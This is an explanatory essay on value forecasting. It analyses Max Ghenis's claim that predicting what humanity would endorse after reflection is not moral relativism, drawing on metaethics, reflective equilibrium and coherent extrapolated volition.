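# Value forecasting: predicting what humanity would endorse after reflection, and why this is not moral relativism

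## What value forecasting is and what moral relativism is

A value forecast is a probabilistic prediction of what a named population will endorse, or would endorse under stated conditions. Endorsement means a favourable attitude that a person keeps after considering it. For example, someone might forecast a 90 per cent chance that most Americans will favour legal marijuana in 2030. A far more ambitious forecast is that humanity would reject torture if it had time to reflect. Reflection here means a specified process of learning, arguing and reconsidering, after which somebody records what people think. The subject belongs partly to ethics, the study of what is right, and partly to metaethics, the study of what kind of claim a moral claim is and what, if anything, could make it true.

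In *Simulating Values*, a chapter of *Society in Silico*, Max Ghenis lists "This is moral relativism" among the objections to value forecasting. He answers that it is not quite relativism, because value forecasting predicts which values humanity would hold after reflection, and a person can predict that without thinking all values equally valid. If the forecast is that humanity would reject torture, for example, "that's not relativism; that's prediction." His reply is four short sentences long, and it depends on several terms (relativism, equal validity, nihilism) that philosophers distinguish and he does not define.

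### Ghenis's proposal

Ghenis comes to the subject from policy analysis. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's profile, *Max Ghenis*, describes him as a policy advocate, a former data scientist at Google and a co-founder of PolicyEngine, a nonprofit whose software calculates the effects of public policy. He publishes his work on value forecasting himself. The chapter is on the website of *Society in Silico* (2026), a forthcoming book about policy simulation that lists no publisher. The accompanying paper, Ghenis's *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (2026), is a preprint on his own web page, and the version he compiled in February 2026 has question marks in place of citations. Both are best read as one researcher's account of work in progress.

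Ghenis proposes first training language models on decades of opinion surveys, including the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked attitudes in the United States since 1972. He would then test whether a model that has seen data only up to 1996 can predict how opinion changed between then and 2021. If it can, he would project what humanity would value after a century or so of reflection in a "post-scarcity" world, one without today's material constraints. AI systems would then aim for those projected values instead of people's current preferences.

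These steps differ in kind. The historical test uses dated forecasts, which are predictions of what values people will hold at a given date, and a later survey can settle each of them. Ghenis has run such tests, with mixed results. The long projection is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what values people would hold under stated conditions. A survey can't settle it, because nobody can survey a population that has reflected for a century in a world without scarcity. Choosing a target for AI systems is a decision about what to do with a forecast.

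Ghenis does not expect reflection to lead everyone to the same values. Society in Silico gives an illustration with made-up figures in which, after reflection, 30 per cent of humanity puts individual liberty first, 25 per cent puts collective welfare first, and the rest are divided among environmental, spiritual and other outlooks. He therefore wants a forecast to express both the disagreement that would remain after reflection and the forecaster's uncertainty about how large it would be. His sample notation gives the probability that humanity values something as 0.3, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.2 to 0.4. This is slightly ambiguous, since 0.3 could be the share of people who hold the value or the chance that humanity as a whole comes to hold it, though the surrounding discussion suggests the share.

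### Earlier inquiries

Ghenis acknowledges that the question is older than his method. The best-known procedure for arriving at considered moral views is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls described in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person starts from considered judgements, the ones she makes when well informed, calm and without a personal stake in the answer. She looks for general principles that would account for them, and where a principle and a judgement clash, she revises one or the other until they agree. Suppose she is sure that torture is always wrong, and also accepts that one should always do whatever saves the most lives. If torturing one person would save several others, she cannot keep both views. In the narrow version of the method, she mostly just makes her initial judgements consistent. In the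 wide version, which Rawls endorsed, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields, and she may end up with a radically different outlook.

Reflective equilibrium is a method of justification, meant to give people who carry it through better grounds for their views. Ghenis instead asks for a prediction of what people would conclude if they went through it. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever consider all the principles and arguments that the ideal calls for, so the forecaster has the difficult task of predicting the outcome of a process that no one has completed.

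A second precursor is *Axiological Futurism* (2021) by John Danaher, then at NUI Galway, which proposes a systematic study of how human values could change. Axiology is the theory of what is good and bad, and Danaher formally defines his project as exploring an "axiological possibility space", roughly the range of values that future civilisations might hold and the routes they might take between them. He separates the question of how values will change from the question of how they should. He also argues that even a believer in eternal moral truths has reason to ask how values will change, because people's awareness of those truths, and their attitudes towards them, have shifted over time. His examples include attitudes to slavery and gruesome torture. He compares his project to scenario planning, in which people map several possible futures and prepare for them, and he doesn't offer a precise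 forecast. Ghenis, by contrast, wants probabilities that later evidence could show to be wrong.

Luke Muehlhauser, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied forecasting to his own values. When he judges which kinds of beings matter morally, for instance, he sees himself as forecasting what his values would be if he knew more facts and had more time to consider moral arguments. To keep himself honest, he would imagine the process of reflection as concretely as possible and make forecasts he could check, such as what he will think about a given case in two months.

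### Relativism, realism and nihilism

The term "moral relativism" usually refers to either of two claims, one about the status of morality and the other an empirical claim about people, called descriptive relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised June 2026) defines descriptive relativism as the claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements are much more significant than whatever they agree on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives the example of a student correcting a teacher, which is disrespectful in some cultures and encouraged by teachers in others.

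Anthropologists have documented many differences of this sort, but how deep they go is open to dispute. Some apparent moral disagreements come from different beliefs about the facts. If one society condemns homosexuality because its members believe it leads to eternal damnation, and another tolerates it because its members don't believe this, the two may not differ in their basic values. On this view, a moral disagreement is fundamental only if it would survive full agreement about the relevant facts. A survey of present opinion cannot by itself show which disagreements would survive.

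Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but it is not true or false absolutely. The usual comparison is with two people in different towns, who can both be right when one says "It is raining" and the other says "It is not raining."

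Moral relativism holds that two societies could reach opposite verdicts on the same lie, in the same circumstances, and both be right, because there are no moral standards beyond each society's own. This differs from the weaker claim that circumstances matter. Nearly everyone agrees that lying in court to avoid a fine is wrong and that lying to a madman to protect his intended victim is not. A person can think so and still hold that each verdict is true for everyone.

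Equal validity is a separate claim from both of these, and holds that no set of values is better founded than any other. If one family beats its children for disobedience, another never would, and a neighbour says that each way is as good as the other, the neighbour is doing more than observing that the families differ. Scholars have made similar claims. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote of "coexisting and equally valid patterns of life", and in 1947, during the United Nations' debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's. The term is also used outside ethics. A review of Paul Boghossian's book *Fear of Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a doctrine called "Equal Validity" about ways of knowing the world, which treats science as just one among many.

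Careful writers distinguish metaethical relativism from the view that all moral standpoints are equally valid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone could consistently hold that moral truth is relative to standpoints and that one standpoint is demonstrably superior to the rest. Most people who call themselves relativists think nobody can *prove* any standpoint objectively superior, but that still leaves room for reasons to prefer one. David Wong, one of the best-known defenders of relativism, argues that some moralities are better than others because they better serve needs that people in every culture share. In everyday argument, though, "moral relativism" often means that all standpoints are equally valid, and Ghenis has this popular sense in mind when he denies that all values are equally valid.

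Many people also associate moral relativism with tolerance, the view that we should not judge or interfere with the practices of societies whose morality differs from ours. *Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) calls this view normative relativism and treats it separately. It is a moral judgement about how to behave, and most philosophers think it does not follow from either descriptive or metaethical relativism.

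Moral realists reject metaethical relativism. They hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If a village enjoys setting dogs on a chained bear, and no villager sees anything wrong with it, a realist says the villagers are mistaken, much as they would be if they all believed seawater was fresh. Most canonical Western philosophers, from Plato to Kant and Mill, held a view of this kind.

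Moral nihilism is the view that nothing is morally right or wrong. A nihilist who finds a wallet in the street may return it out of kindness or fear of the police, but does not think that returning it is right or that keeping it would be wrong. J. L. Mackie gave the standard defence of a closely related position, the error theory. He argued that moral claims attribute to actions a property of wrongness or goodness quite unlike anything we can observe. He concluded that, since we have no good reason to believe such properties exist, the claims that presuppose them are all false.

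Ghenis answers the charge of relativism by calling value forecasting "empirical, not nihilistic", which treats relativism and nihilism as nearly the same. Wong notes that some critics also link the two, fearing that relativism slides into nihilism. Strictly defined, however, the two views are incompatible. A relativist thinks that "Polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to a standard, while a nihilist thinks that no such sentence is ever true in any sense that matters.

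### Describing an attitude and making a moral judgement

A claim about what people think is right differs from a claim about what is right, even when the two share most of their words. "Most Norwegians think that slavery is unjust" describes an attitude, whereas "Slavery is unjust" is a moral judgement. A questionnaire could confirm or refute the first claim, whatever its writer thought about slavery. A slave trader could consistently assert that claim, but if he sincerely called slavery unjust, he would be condemning his own business.

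Historians routinely distinguish between describing a moral view and endorsing it. A historian can report that most white South Carolinians in the eighteenth century thought slavery was just without agreeing with them. Danaher makes the same point with an example from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. A modern scholar can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, without believing in it. Danaher suggests that people who study future values can likewise explore moral outlooks they do not share.

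David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no claim about how we should act follows logically from factual claims alone. For example, "Slavery is unjust" does not follow from any number of facts about Norwegian opinion without a further premise about what makes things unjust.

Several theories of morality tie judgements to attitudes more closely than this. Emotivists hold that moral sentences express feelings, so that "Nelson Mandela is a good man" is rather like "Hurrah for Mandela!" Cheering for Mandela is still different from stating that most people would cheer for him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jesse Prinz holds that an action's wrongness depends on an observer's disapproval, and that the truth of a moral judgement is relative to the feelings of the person who makes it. Muehlhauser comes closest to treating judgements as forecasts, because for him to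 judge something wrong is to forecast that he would disapprove of it after reflection. But he is forecasting his own attitudes. Under all of these views, reporting what other people think, or would think, is different from making that judgement oneself.

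## Why a forecast that humanity would reject torture is not relativism

The forecast that humanity would reject torture is easy to confuse with three other claims. Written out separately, the four are:

- F: Most people would reject torture after reflection of kind R, with probability p.
- W: Torture is wrong.
- E: All values are equally valid.
- M: Moral truth is relative to a group's standards.

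R is the process of reflection the forecaster has in mind, and p is the probability she assigns to the result. Suppose, for example, that R is a six-month programme in which a random sample of the world's adults read about torture, hear the best arguments on every side, discuss them and then vote in secret, and that p is 0.9.

One claim entails another if the first can't be true while the second is false. "Anna is a widow" entails "Anna once had a spouse", but it doesn't entail "Anna is old", because there are young widows. Similarly, if someone can accept F and deny W without contradicting themselves, then F does not entail W. F entails none of the other three claims, and none of them entails F.

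### Four people who agree on the forecast

Imagine that a research institute asks four people how likely it is that most participants would reject torture, and all four answer 0.9.

One of them is a moral realist, who believes torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. She didn't learn this from a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who are more confident of some plain moral convictions, such as that the Holocaust was wrong, than of any argument for relativism, and she feels this way about torture. She accepts F because she thinks people judge better once they set aside prejudice, ideology and self-interest, and she expects six months of study to help them do so. If the vote goes as she predicts, she will say that people have come to believe something that was already true.

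A metaethical relativist can also sincerely say that torture is wrong. She thinks this judgement is true relative to her own society's standards, and that no moral judgement is true absolutely. In an essay on moral relativism, Boghossian says many thoughtful people come to this kind of view because they can't see where absolute facts about right and wrong would come from without a god to decree them. They give up moral absolutes but keep their moral convictions. A relativist doesn't have to think that every society's standards are as good as her own. Thomas Scanlon, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a mild relativist, holds that a person can respect another society's norms and still have cogent reasons to prefer her own. If most people came to reject torture, a relativist could call this progress on the grounds that their basic standards had always condemned cruelty and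 they had finally recognized that this ruled out torture. Relativists can similarly explain the end of American slavery as people coming to accept the implications of values they already held.

The believer in equal validity feels the same revulsion at torture as the two women. He accepts relativism about moral truth and also believes that no society's standards are better founded than any other's, including standards that permit torture. MacFarlane reports in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes* that Boghossian traces the appeal of equal validity about ways of knowing partly to a reluctance, after colonialism, to criticise other cultures as inferior. A similar reluctance may explain this man's view of values. He accepts F because he has read many surveys and thinks opinion is moving that way. He thinks the vote would record a change from one set of values to another, with neither better than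 the other.

Finally, the nihilist thinks that nothing is right or wrong, torture included. His reasons for accepting F are psychological. The philosopher Michael Ruse argues that evolution has conditioned people to hold certain moral beliefs whatever the evidence for or against them. The nihilist expects a horror of cruelty to be among these, and to survive six months of reading. He may well share it. In a passage from his 1977 book on ethics, reproduced in LibreTexts' *JL Mackie*, J. L. Mackie wrote that a man could hold strong and thoroughly conventional moral views while believing that they were simply attitudes and policies that he and other people held. Philosophers dispute whether someone who thinks all moral claims are false can sincerely go on making them. But the nihilist can accept F without making a moral claim, because he only has to predict how other people will vote.

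| Position | F: most people would reject torture after reflection | W: torture is wrong | E: all values are equally valid | M: moral truth is relative to a group's standards | What the predicted vote would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realist | Accepts | Accepts, as true for everyone | Rejects | Rejects | People catching up with the truth |
| Metaethical relativist | Accepts | Accepts, as true relative to her society's standards | Rejects | Accepts | People seeing what their own standards imply |
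| Believer in equal validity | Accepts | Accepts only as true by his own standards, which are no better founded than a torturer's | Accepts | Accepts | A change, neither better nor worse |
| Moral nihilist | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts only in the sense that no values have any foundation | Rejects | A change in people's feelings |

The nihilist accepts F and rejects W, so F does not entail that torture is wrong. The realist accepts F and rejects both E and M, so F entails neither form of relativism. F is also compatible with both forms, since the believer in equal validity accepts F, E and M. The nihilist agrees that no values are better founded than any others, because he thinks none have any foundation. But most people who say that all values are equally valid usually mean that every way of life has some merit, and he would disagree with that.

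The four could also change their forecast without having to change any other view. Suppose they read a study in which people who had spent months discussing terrorism became much more willing to allow torture, and all four lower their estimate from 0.9 to 0.3. The realist concludes that people can study a question for months and still get it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objectivists (its name for those who think some moral judgements are true for everyone) claim that there is ordinarily a rational basis for overcoming moral disagreements, not that people would actually come to agree.

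A relativist may hold that moral truth depends on what a society's fundamental standards imply, so most of its members can be mistaken about their own morality. If her society's standards condemn cruelty, she too can say that torture is wrong by those standards even if a majority votes for it. Nihilists and people who think all moral views are equally valid don't base their views on how people would vote.

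On some theories of morality, F does entail W. If "wrong" just means "what most people would reject after reflection", then torture is wrong if the prediction that they would reject it is true. But the entailment depends on that definition, which all four of the people above could reject without withdrawing their forecast. Other theories that tie morality to attitudes don't make F entail W. Jesse Prinz's view, for example, ties moral truth to the speaker's own feelings. If 90 per cent of the participants came to disapprove of torture, they would speak truly when they called it wrong, but the 10 per cent who approved of it would also speak truly when they called it right.

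In a passage reproduced on the quotation page *J. L. Mackie*, Mackie compares a world that contains objective values with one that does not. He allows that people could value things and think things wrong in just the same way in both, but insists that the worlds would still differ, because in one of them something would back up people's moral concern. The institute's programme would produce the same vote in either world, so nobody could tell from the vote which one we live in.

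### Testing the difference

A forecast can be tested against evidence about people's attitudes, which is one way to distinguish it from a claim that all moral views are equally valid. If the institute runs its programme and 60 per cent of participants vote in favour of torture, the prediction that most people would reject it has failed. One failure doesn't show that a probability of 0.9 was a foolish estimate, since one in ten such predictions should fail. But a forecaster who kept giving 0.9 to things that didn't happen would have to admit that her estimates were bad.

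The same vote is no evidence against equal validity. Someone who believes in it thinks the values of the 60 per cent and the 40 per cent are equally well founded, and would think so even if the vote had been 90 to 10 or unanimous. The disagreement doesn't oblige opponents of equal validity to accept it either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people hold diverse views about how human beings came to exist, and it doesn't follow that no account is correct. It also notes that Brazilians love football, Pakistanis prefer cricket and Mongolians are passionate about horse racing, but no one would explain this by the absence of an objectively superior game. If all three nations took up cricket, that wouldn't prove cricket was the superior game.

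Attitudes still matter indirectly to the debate about relativism, because most arguments for metaethical relativism start from deep moral disagreement and add that reason probably couldn't settle it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, metaethical relativism would probably have few proponents if people generally came to doubt that the disagreement was deep. A long run of successful forecasts of agreement would therefore make relativism less attractive, but it wouldn't refute relativism, because a relativist can hold that every society happens to have standards that forbid torture.

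This test is harder to apply to Ghenis's long-range forecast, which no survey can settle. Evidence from shorter exercises can only make his prediction more or less likely. Still, the prediction would be false if humanity reflected for a century and then endorsed torture, whereas no vote, however long people had thought about it, would disprove the relativist claim that all moral views are equally valid.

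Suppose someone reverses the forecast and predicts, with probability 0.9, that most people would *endorse* torture after reflection of kind R. This is the same kind of forecast as F, because it concerns the same people and the same six-month programme, and the same vote would settle it. Yet a campaigner for political prisoners could, without contradicting herself, make this forecast in alarm and still think torture is wrong. She might have particular reason to make it because, as Danaher notes, even people who are convinced that today's morality is correct should care about how it might change, if only to protect it.

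A visitor to Charleston in 1750 could have correctly predicted that most white South Carolinians would still approve of slavery in 1800, but their approval would not have made slavery any less unjust.

*Does "The Future" Have Moral Authority?*, an article on the Christian apologetics website Reasons for God, makes the same argument with human trafficking. Its author says that no one he asks will admit that trafficking would become good if it became commonplace and widely accepted. Some of his friends protest instead that people will never approve of trafficking. They may well be right, but their prediction doesn't answer his question of whether approval would make trafficking good.

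A defender of reflection could object that this example is too easy, because people might come to tolerate trafficking through propaganda or greed, and R is meant to guard against such influences. Suppose instead that thousands of well-informed people heard every argument and still endorsed torture. Perhaps we should then re-examine our own reasons, since they may have noticed something we missed. Their verdict would be evidence about whether torture is wrong, but it wouldn't make torture right, just as a second medical opinion is evidence about a disease but doesn't cause it. We might also conclude that something had gone wrong with the reflection.

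F is a real prediction only if R is described without assuming that it ends in the rejection of torture. If we said that no process ending in support for torture could be genuine reflection, F would be true by definition. In Society in Silico, Ghenis considers the objection that his choice of what counts as reflection smuggles in values, and he calls it a "fair critique".

The reversed forecast, that humanity would endorse torture after reflection, raises the most difficulty for relativists. An appraiser relativist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term, judges everyone's actions by her own society's standards, so for her torture stays wrong wherever it happens. An agent relativist judges people by the standards of the society they belong to. She might have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that torturers would do no wrong in a future society that endorsed torture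 after reflection. A realist who made the same forecast would say that the future society was mistaken. Bernard Williams thought it inappropriate to call an outlook just or unjust when it isn't a real option for us, and gave the example of a medieval samurai's. He might have said the same of people separated from us by a century of reflection, in which case their endorsement would not make torture right either.

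### The separate case of descriptive relativism

Descriptive relativism, the claim that people or societies disagree deeply about morality, is different because it is an empirical claim, so a forecast can support or contradict it. It counts against descriptive relativism if people would converge on most moral questions after reflection, and in its favour if they would still disagree.

A forecast that societies would eventually agree doesn't contradict descriptive relativism if the relativist only claims that they disagree deeply today. *Cultural and Moral Relativism*, in the Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science, gives a stronger definition: there are "pervasive and irresolvable moral disagreements" between individuals or cultures. Someone who forecasts that reflection would resolve most of these disagreements has to reject that claim.

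A story from Herodotus shows how such a forecast differs from relativism. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks at his court what price would persuade them to eat their dead fathers' bodies, as a people called the Callatiae did. They said that nothing would. He then asked some Callatiae whether they would ever burn their fathers' bodies, as the Greeks did, and they were horrified. A forecaster might predict that if the two groups lived together for a year and talked about it, they would agree that both customs were ways of honouring a parent. This prediction is consistent with their first reactions, and contradicts only the claim that nothing could ever have settled their disagreement.

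The torture forecast alone does not contradict even the stronger form of descriptive relativism, because it concerns a single practice and "most people" allows for a large minority. Suppose that after reflection 85 per cent of humanity would reject torture, and that the other 15 per cent all live in a few countries where nearly everyone would endorse it. The forecast would be true, but societies would still disagree deeply about torture.

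Ghenis's wider expectations lean towards descriptive relativism. In his illustration of humanity after reflection, no outlook has more than 30 per cent support. This is compatible with his torture example, because people who rank their values differently can still agree about particular acts. Someone who puts individual liberty first and someone who puts collective welfare first may both reject torture. David Wong thinks many real moral differences are of this sort, with societies sharing values such as individual rights and social utility but ranking them differently. Sissela Bok and Michael Walzer have each proposed that all societies share a minimal morality.

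Before counting people as supporters of torture, a forecaster also has to check that they really disagree with those who reject it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an outsider may mistake the ritual infliction of pain for a punishment meant to deter wrongdoing, while those involved see it as purging the community of an impurity. A survey that recorded the ritual as approval of torture might report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

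The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that doubts about translation set a limit on how far people could disagree. If we translate a foreign word as "tree" and then find that the people who use it seem to have one false belief after another about trees, we should eventually suspect that the word means something else. Davidson thought the same held for moral words, so societies could not disagree about morality on a large scale. If he is right, we could know that descriptive relativism is false without doing any surveys. His critics reply that moral words may be more like "amusing", since people laugh at very different things and nobody takes this as a sign of bad translation. The critics' comparison seems fair for much of morality. Even if Davidson is right, his argument may still leave room for a great deal of disagreement beyond the most basic values, so a forecaster would still have something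 to find out.

### How far Ghenis's reply succeeds

Ghenis successfully defends the forecast against the charge that it implies all moral views are equally valid. He could have said the same about metaethical relativism, since the forecast doesn't entail that either.

But his choice of example makes the reply look stronger than it is. Nearly all his readers condemn torture, so the forecast that humanity would reject it sounds like a firm moral stand, which people don't expect from a relativist. The reply would work equally well for a forecast that humanity would endorse torture, since that would also be a prediction and not relativism.

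The torture example may be persuasive partly because people are more likely to regard a moral issue as objective when they see a consensus on it. The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found this correlation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Readers who hear that humanity would agree to reject torture may therefore take this as a claim that torture is objectively wrong. This is a guess about Ghenis's readers, since the research was not about forecasts.

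His remark that value forecasting is "empirical, not nihilistic" has a similar weakness. "Empirical" describes how we could answer a question, while nihilism is a view about morality, and one person can combine the two, as the nihilist who predicted the vote on torture did. So the remark is true of the method, but we can't infer from it the moral views of the person using it. Similarly, someone who accepts the forecast may still be a relativist.

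The reply also gives no reason to think that torture is wrong. Ghenis doesn't claim otherwise, and he writes earlier in the chapter that his proposal "isn't about finding moral truth".

The last step of Ghenis's proposal, which makes projected values the target for AI systems, has a more serious gap. A critic might call this step relativism because, if projected values decide what a powerful system does, right and wrong seem to depend on what people would think. Replying that prediction isn't relativism doesn't answer her, since she objects to using the prediction as a target. She could add that the target is a distribution, in which each outlook counts according to how many people would hold it, regardless of how well founded it is. To answer her, Ghenis would need a bridge principle, a premise that leads from what people would endorse to what ought to be done, and some such principles would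 reintroduce relativism.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Ghenis suggests a defence of this step. He writes that "we don't know the right values with certainty", and concludes that a forecast of considered values may be the most responsible target anyone can specify. A realist could agree, because the argument assumes that there are right values to be uncertain about. But it is an argument about how to act under uncertainty, and he would have to defend it separately, because the distinction between relativism and prediction does not support it.

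### Whether forecasting gives up on moral truth

Ghenis's introduction to his project invites another objection. He asks whether giving AI systems good values might be a matter of forecasting where values are heading instead of finding the "correct" ones (the quotation marks are his). A critic could say that replacing one question with the other already gives up on moral truth, whatever Ghenis later says about relativism.

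A forecast can leave a moral question open without denying that it has an answer. A pollster who forecasts how many Americans will believe in evolution in 2050 is predicting opinion, not denying that evolution happened. Ghenis compares value forecasting to economics and meteorology, and an economist can forecast next year's unemployment without saying how much there ought to be.

Anthropology offers an older precedent in Franz Boas, who thought that scientific anthropologists had to understand each society in its own terms and pass no moral judgement on its practices. A researcher could follow this rule in the field and still privately believe that some of what she had seen was cruel. But some of Boas's students drew ethical conclusions from the method. One of them, Melville Herskovits, wrote that in practice "the philosophy of relativism is a philosophy of tolerance." In its 1947 statement,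 the American Anthropological Association went further and declared that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom." Fieldwork could not establish this claim about what freedom is. These anthropologists had turned a rule about postponing moral judgement into a moral position, and value forecasters could make the same mistake.

Forecasters would be making a claim about the nature of morality if they replaced the question of what is right with the forecast. A forecaster might do this openly, by saying that moral correctness is just what people would endorse after reflection. He could be right, but he would be defending a metaethical theory and could no longer say that he was leaving the question open.

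It can also happen without anyone saying so. A researcher can put off judgement indefinitely, but an AI system that controls something important has to act. If its designers make the forecast its only standard, they have decided how it should act, even if they think they are neutral.

Someone who believes in moral truth can still use a forecast as fallible evidence of it. She might think that careful reflection usually brings people closer to the truth. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, distinguishes moral improvement from mere change on his blog, Cold Takes. He wants to make ethical choices that will still look good after our ethics have improved. He expects most readers to accept that some moral changes are progress, whether or not they believe in objective moral truth. But to apply his standard, we need some idea of what would count as an improvement, and we can't get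 that from a forecast of how opinion will change.

One way to find out how someone is using the forecast is to ask what an AI system should do if the best available forecast were that humanity would come to endorse torture. If he says the system should go along with torture, he is using the forecast as his standard of right and wrong. If he says it should refuse, he is relying on some other standard and should say what it is. Ghenis proposes that AI systems should avoid catastrophically violating the values of any significant fraction of people. This would offer some protection if a sizeable minority still rejected torture, but none if nearly everyone had come to endorse it.

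## How to frame the question

"Would humanity reject torture after reflection?" is too vague to forecast. Two people could both give a probability of 0.9 while thinking of different populations, kinds of reflection and even acts, and no result could show whose forecast was better. To make the question usable, a forecaster has to specify which people's values she is predicting, which proposition they will judge, what reflection they will do first, what counts as endorsement, what form her answer will take, and how it will be scored.

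### Whose values and which proposition

"Humanity" might mean everyone now alive, everyone alive in 2100, or everyone who has ever lived. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article about what a very advanced AI system should aim for, counts everyone now alive, including young children and people in uncontacted tribes, but leaves out animals and the dead. One reason it gives is that "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone involved in politics today. The living could decide, after reflection, to give some weight to the dead. A commenter on the article doubts that this boundary is as natural as it looks and lists alternatives, such as weighting people by their present influence or including the people who would have existed in future generations.

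The weighting can change the answer a lot. Suppose 80 per cent of people reject a practice in a country of 90 million, and 20 per cent reject it in a country of 10 million. Counting each person equally gives a rejection rate of 74 per cent, while counting each country equally gives 50 per cent. Ghenis asks about humanity, but the General Social Survey covers only Americans, and he acknowledges that he has not tested his method on other countries.

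Choosing a date also changes the population, since most people who will be adults in 2100 have not been born. Society in Silico attributes part of the change in American opinion since the 1970s to generational replacement, in which younger people hold different views from their elders and keep them as they age. Surveys could therefore record a large shift over fifty years even if no adult changed their mind. So extending the trend isn't enough to predict what people would conclude after thinking a question through.

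The proposition has to keep its meaning for as long as the forecast runs. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2022) notes in *Future value change* that privacy has changed from a physical idea into one about information. If someone had predicted in 1900 that people would value privacy in 2000, we might now disagree about whether the prediction came true. Hopster's other example is sustainability, which became widely endorsed only in the last decades of the twentieth century, so few earlier forecasters would have thought to ask about it.

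A forecasting question is clearer if it describes an act instead of naming a value. The sentence "Police officers may hold a prisoner's head under water to make him talk" will probably mean much the same in a century, whereas people already argue about which acts the word "torture" covers. The circumstances matter too, because someone who rejects torture in general may accept it in a particular emergency.

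### Three quantities

Even with a fixed population and proposition, the forecaster could be predicting any of three things.

| Quantity | Example about torture | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What people will hold at a date | Most adults in thirty named countries will tell a survey in 2040 that torture is never acceptable | The 2040 survey |
| What people would hold after a specified finite process | Most of a random sample of the world's adults would vote against torture after six months of study and discussion | Running the programme |
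| What people would hold under ideal conditions | Most people would reject torture if they knew every relevant fact and had considered every argument | Nothing that anyone could do |

A sensible forecaster could give the three examples different probabilities. She might give the 2040 survey only 0.5, because a wave of terrorist attacks could come shortly before it. She might give the six-month programme 0.9, because its participants would have time to get over their first reactions. She might lower this to 0.8 for ideal conditions, because there could be a good argument for torture nobody has thought of yet. Ghenis's long projection is a finite process in principle, but it is so long and loosely described that in practice it is as untestable as the ideal.

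Holden Karnofsky distinguishes what he will think in the future from what he would think after reflection. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, he calls himself a "moral quasi-realist", meaning that he doesn't think morality is objective but still cares what a future Holden who had reflected and learned more would think of his choices today. When a reader objected that his future self might have been taken in by propaganda, Karnofsky replied that he was asking what a future Holden would think if he had done the sorts of things Karnofsky expects to lead to progress, not what future Holden will think. If Karnofsky is likely to join a cult in 2035, that should affect a forecast of his opinions in 2040 but not a forecast of what he would think after years of careful study.

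This difference matters even more for whole societies. If a society's values drifted at random, its past values would still tend to look less like its present ones the further back anyone looked. People in every period could then see history as a long approach to their own opinions. So a steady trend towards the values we now hold doesn't show that reflection produced it. Karnofsky responds that he counts particular changes, such as the growing acceptance of homosexuality, as progress because he endorses them. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. A forecaster has to list the "activities that lead to progress" before anyone knows the result, or the forecast will be true by definition.

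Arbital gives two reasons against asking an AI system what civilisation will think in a thousand years. The system would affect the answer. Even if it did nothing, people might by then have tinkered with their brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss.

### What kind of reflection

Ghenis lists four conditions for a long-range forecast: material abundance, access to good information, time and institutions for deliberation, and the absence of political manipulation. All four would change people's circumstances without making the people themselves cleverer or kinder.

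Each condition needs more detail before anyone could use it in a forecast. "Time to deliberate" could mean a weekend or a decade. "Abundance" could mean that nobody goes hungry, or that nobody needs to work. "No manipulation" is the hardest to specify, because someone has to decide whether a moving film about a torture victim counts as information or as manipulation.

The best-known account of reflection under ideal conditions is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky asks what goal people should give a superintelligent AI system. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which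 Fred wants box B.

Yudkowsky describes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", with several further conditions. Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. Thinking faster also covers thinking better. For example, someone with a complicated plan for reaching a banana would find a simpler one with another week's thought. We would also be more like the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to murder him, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Finally, we would have "grown up farther together", because people form their values in company, and a prediction of what each of us would conclude alone would miss that influence.

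Ghenis and Yudkowsky both change the conditions in which people think, but Yudkowsky also changes the people themselves. Someone who wished to be rid of a cruel streak would lose it under Yudkowsky's definition, but could keep it for the whole century under Ghenis's if abundance and good information did nothing to soften it. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't mention material abundance, which is central for Ghenis because he thinks scarcity shapes what people value. Both have to separate good influences from bad ones. Yudkowsky suggests that the process might ignore some social forces, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

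Yudkowsky also names three ways such a prediction can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when he wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. If the distance is short, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, but if it is long, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Of these, a probability can express only spread, so a forecaster who expects muddle or distance has to report it separately.

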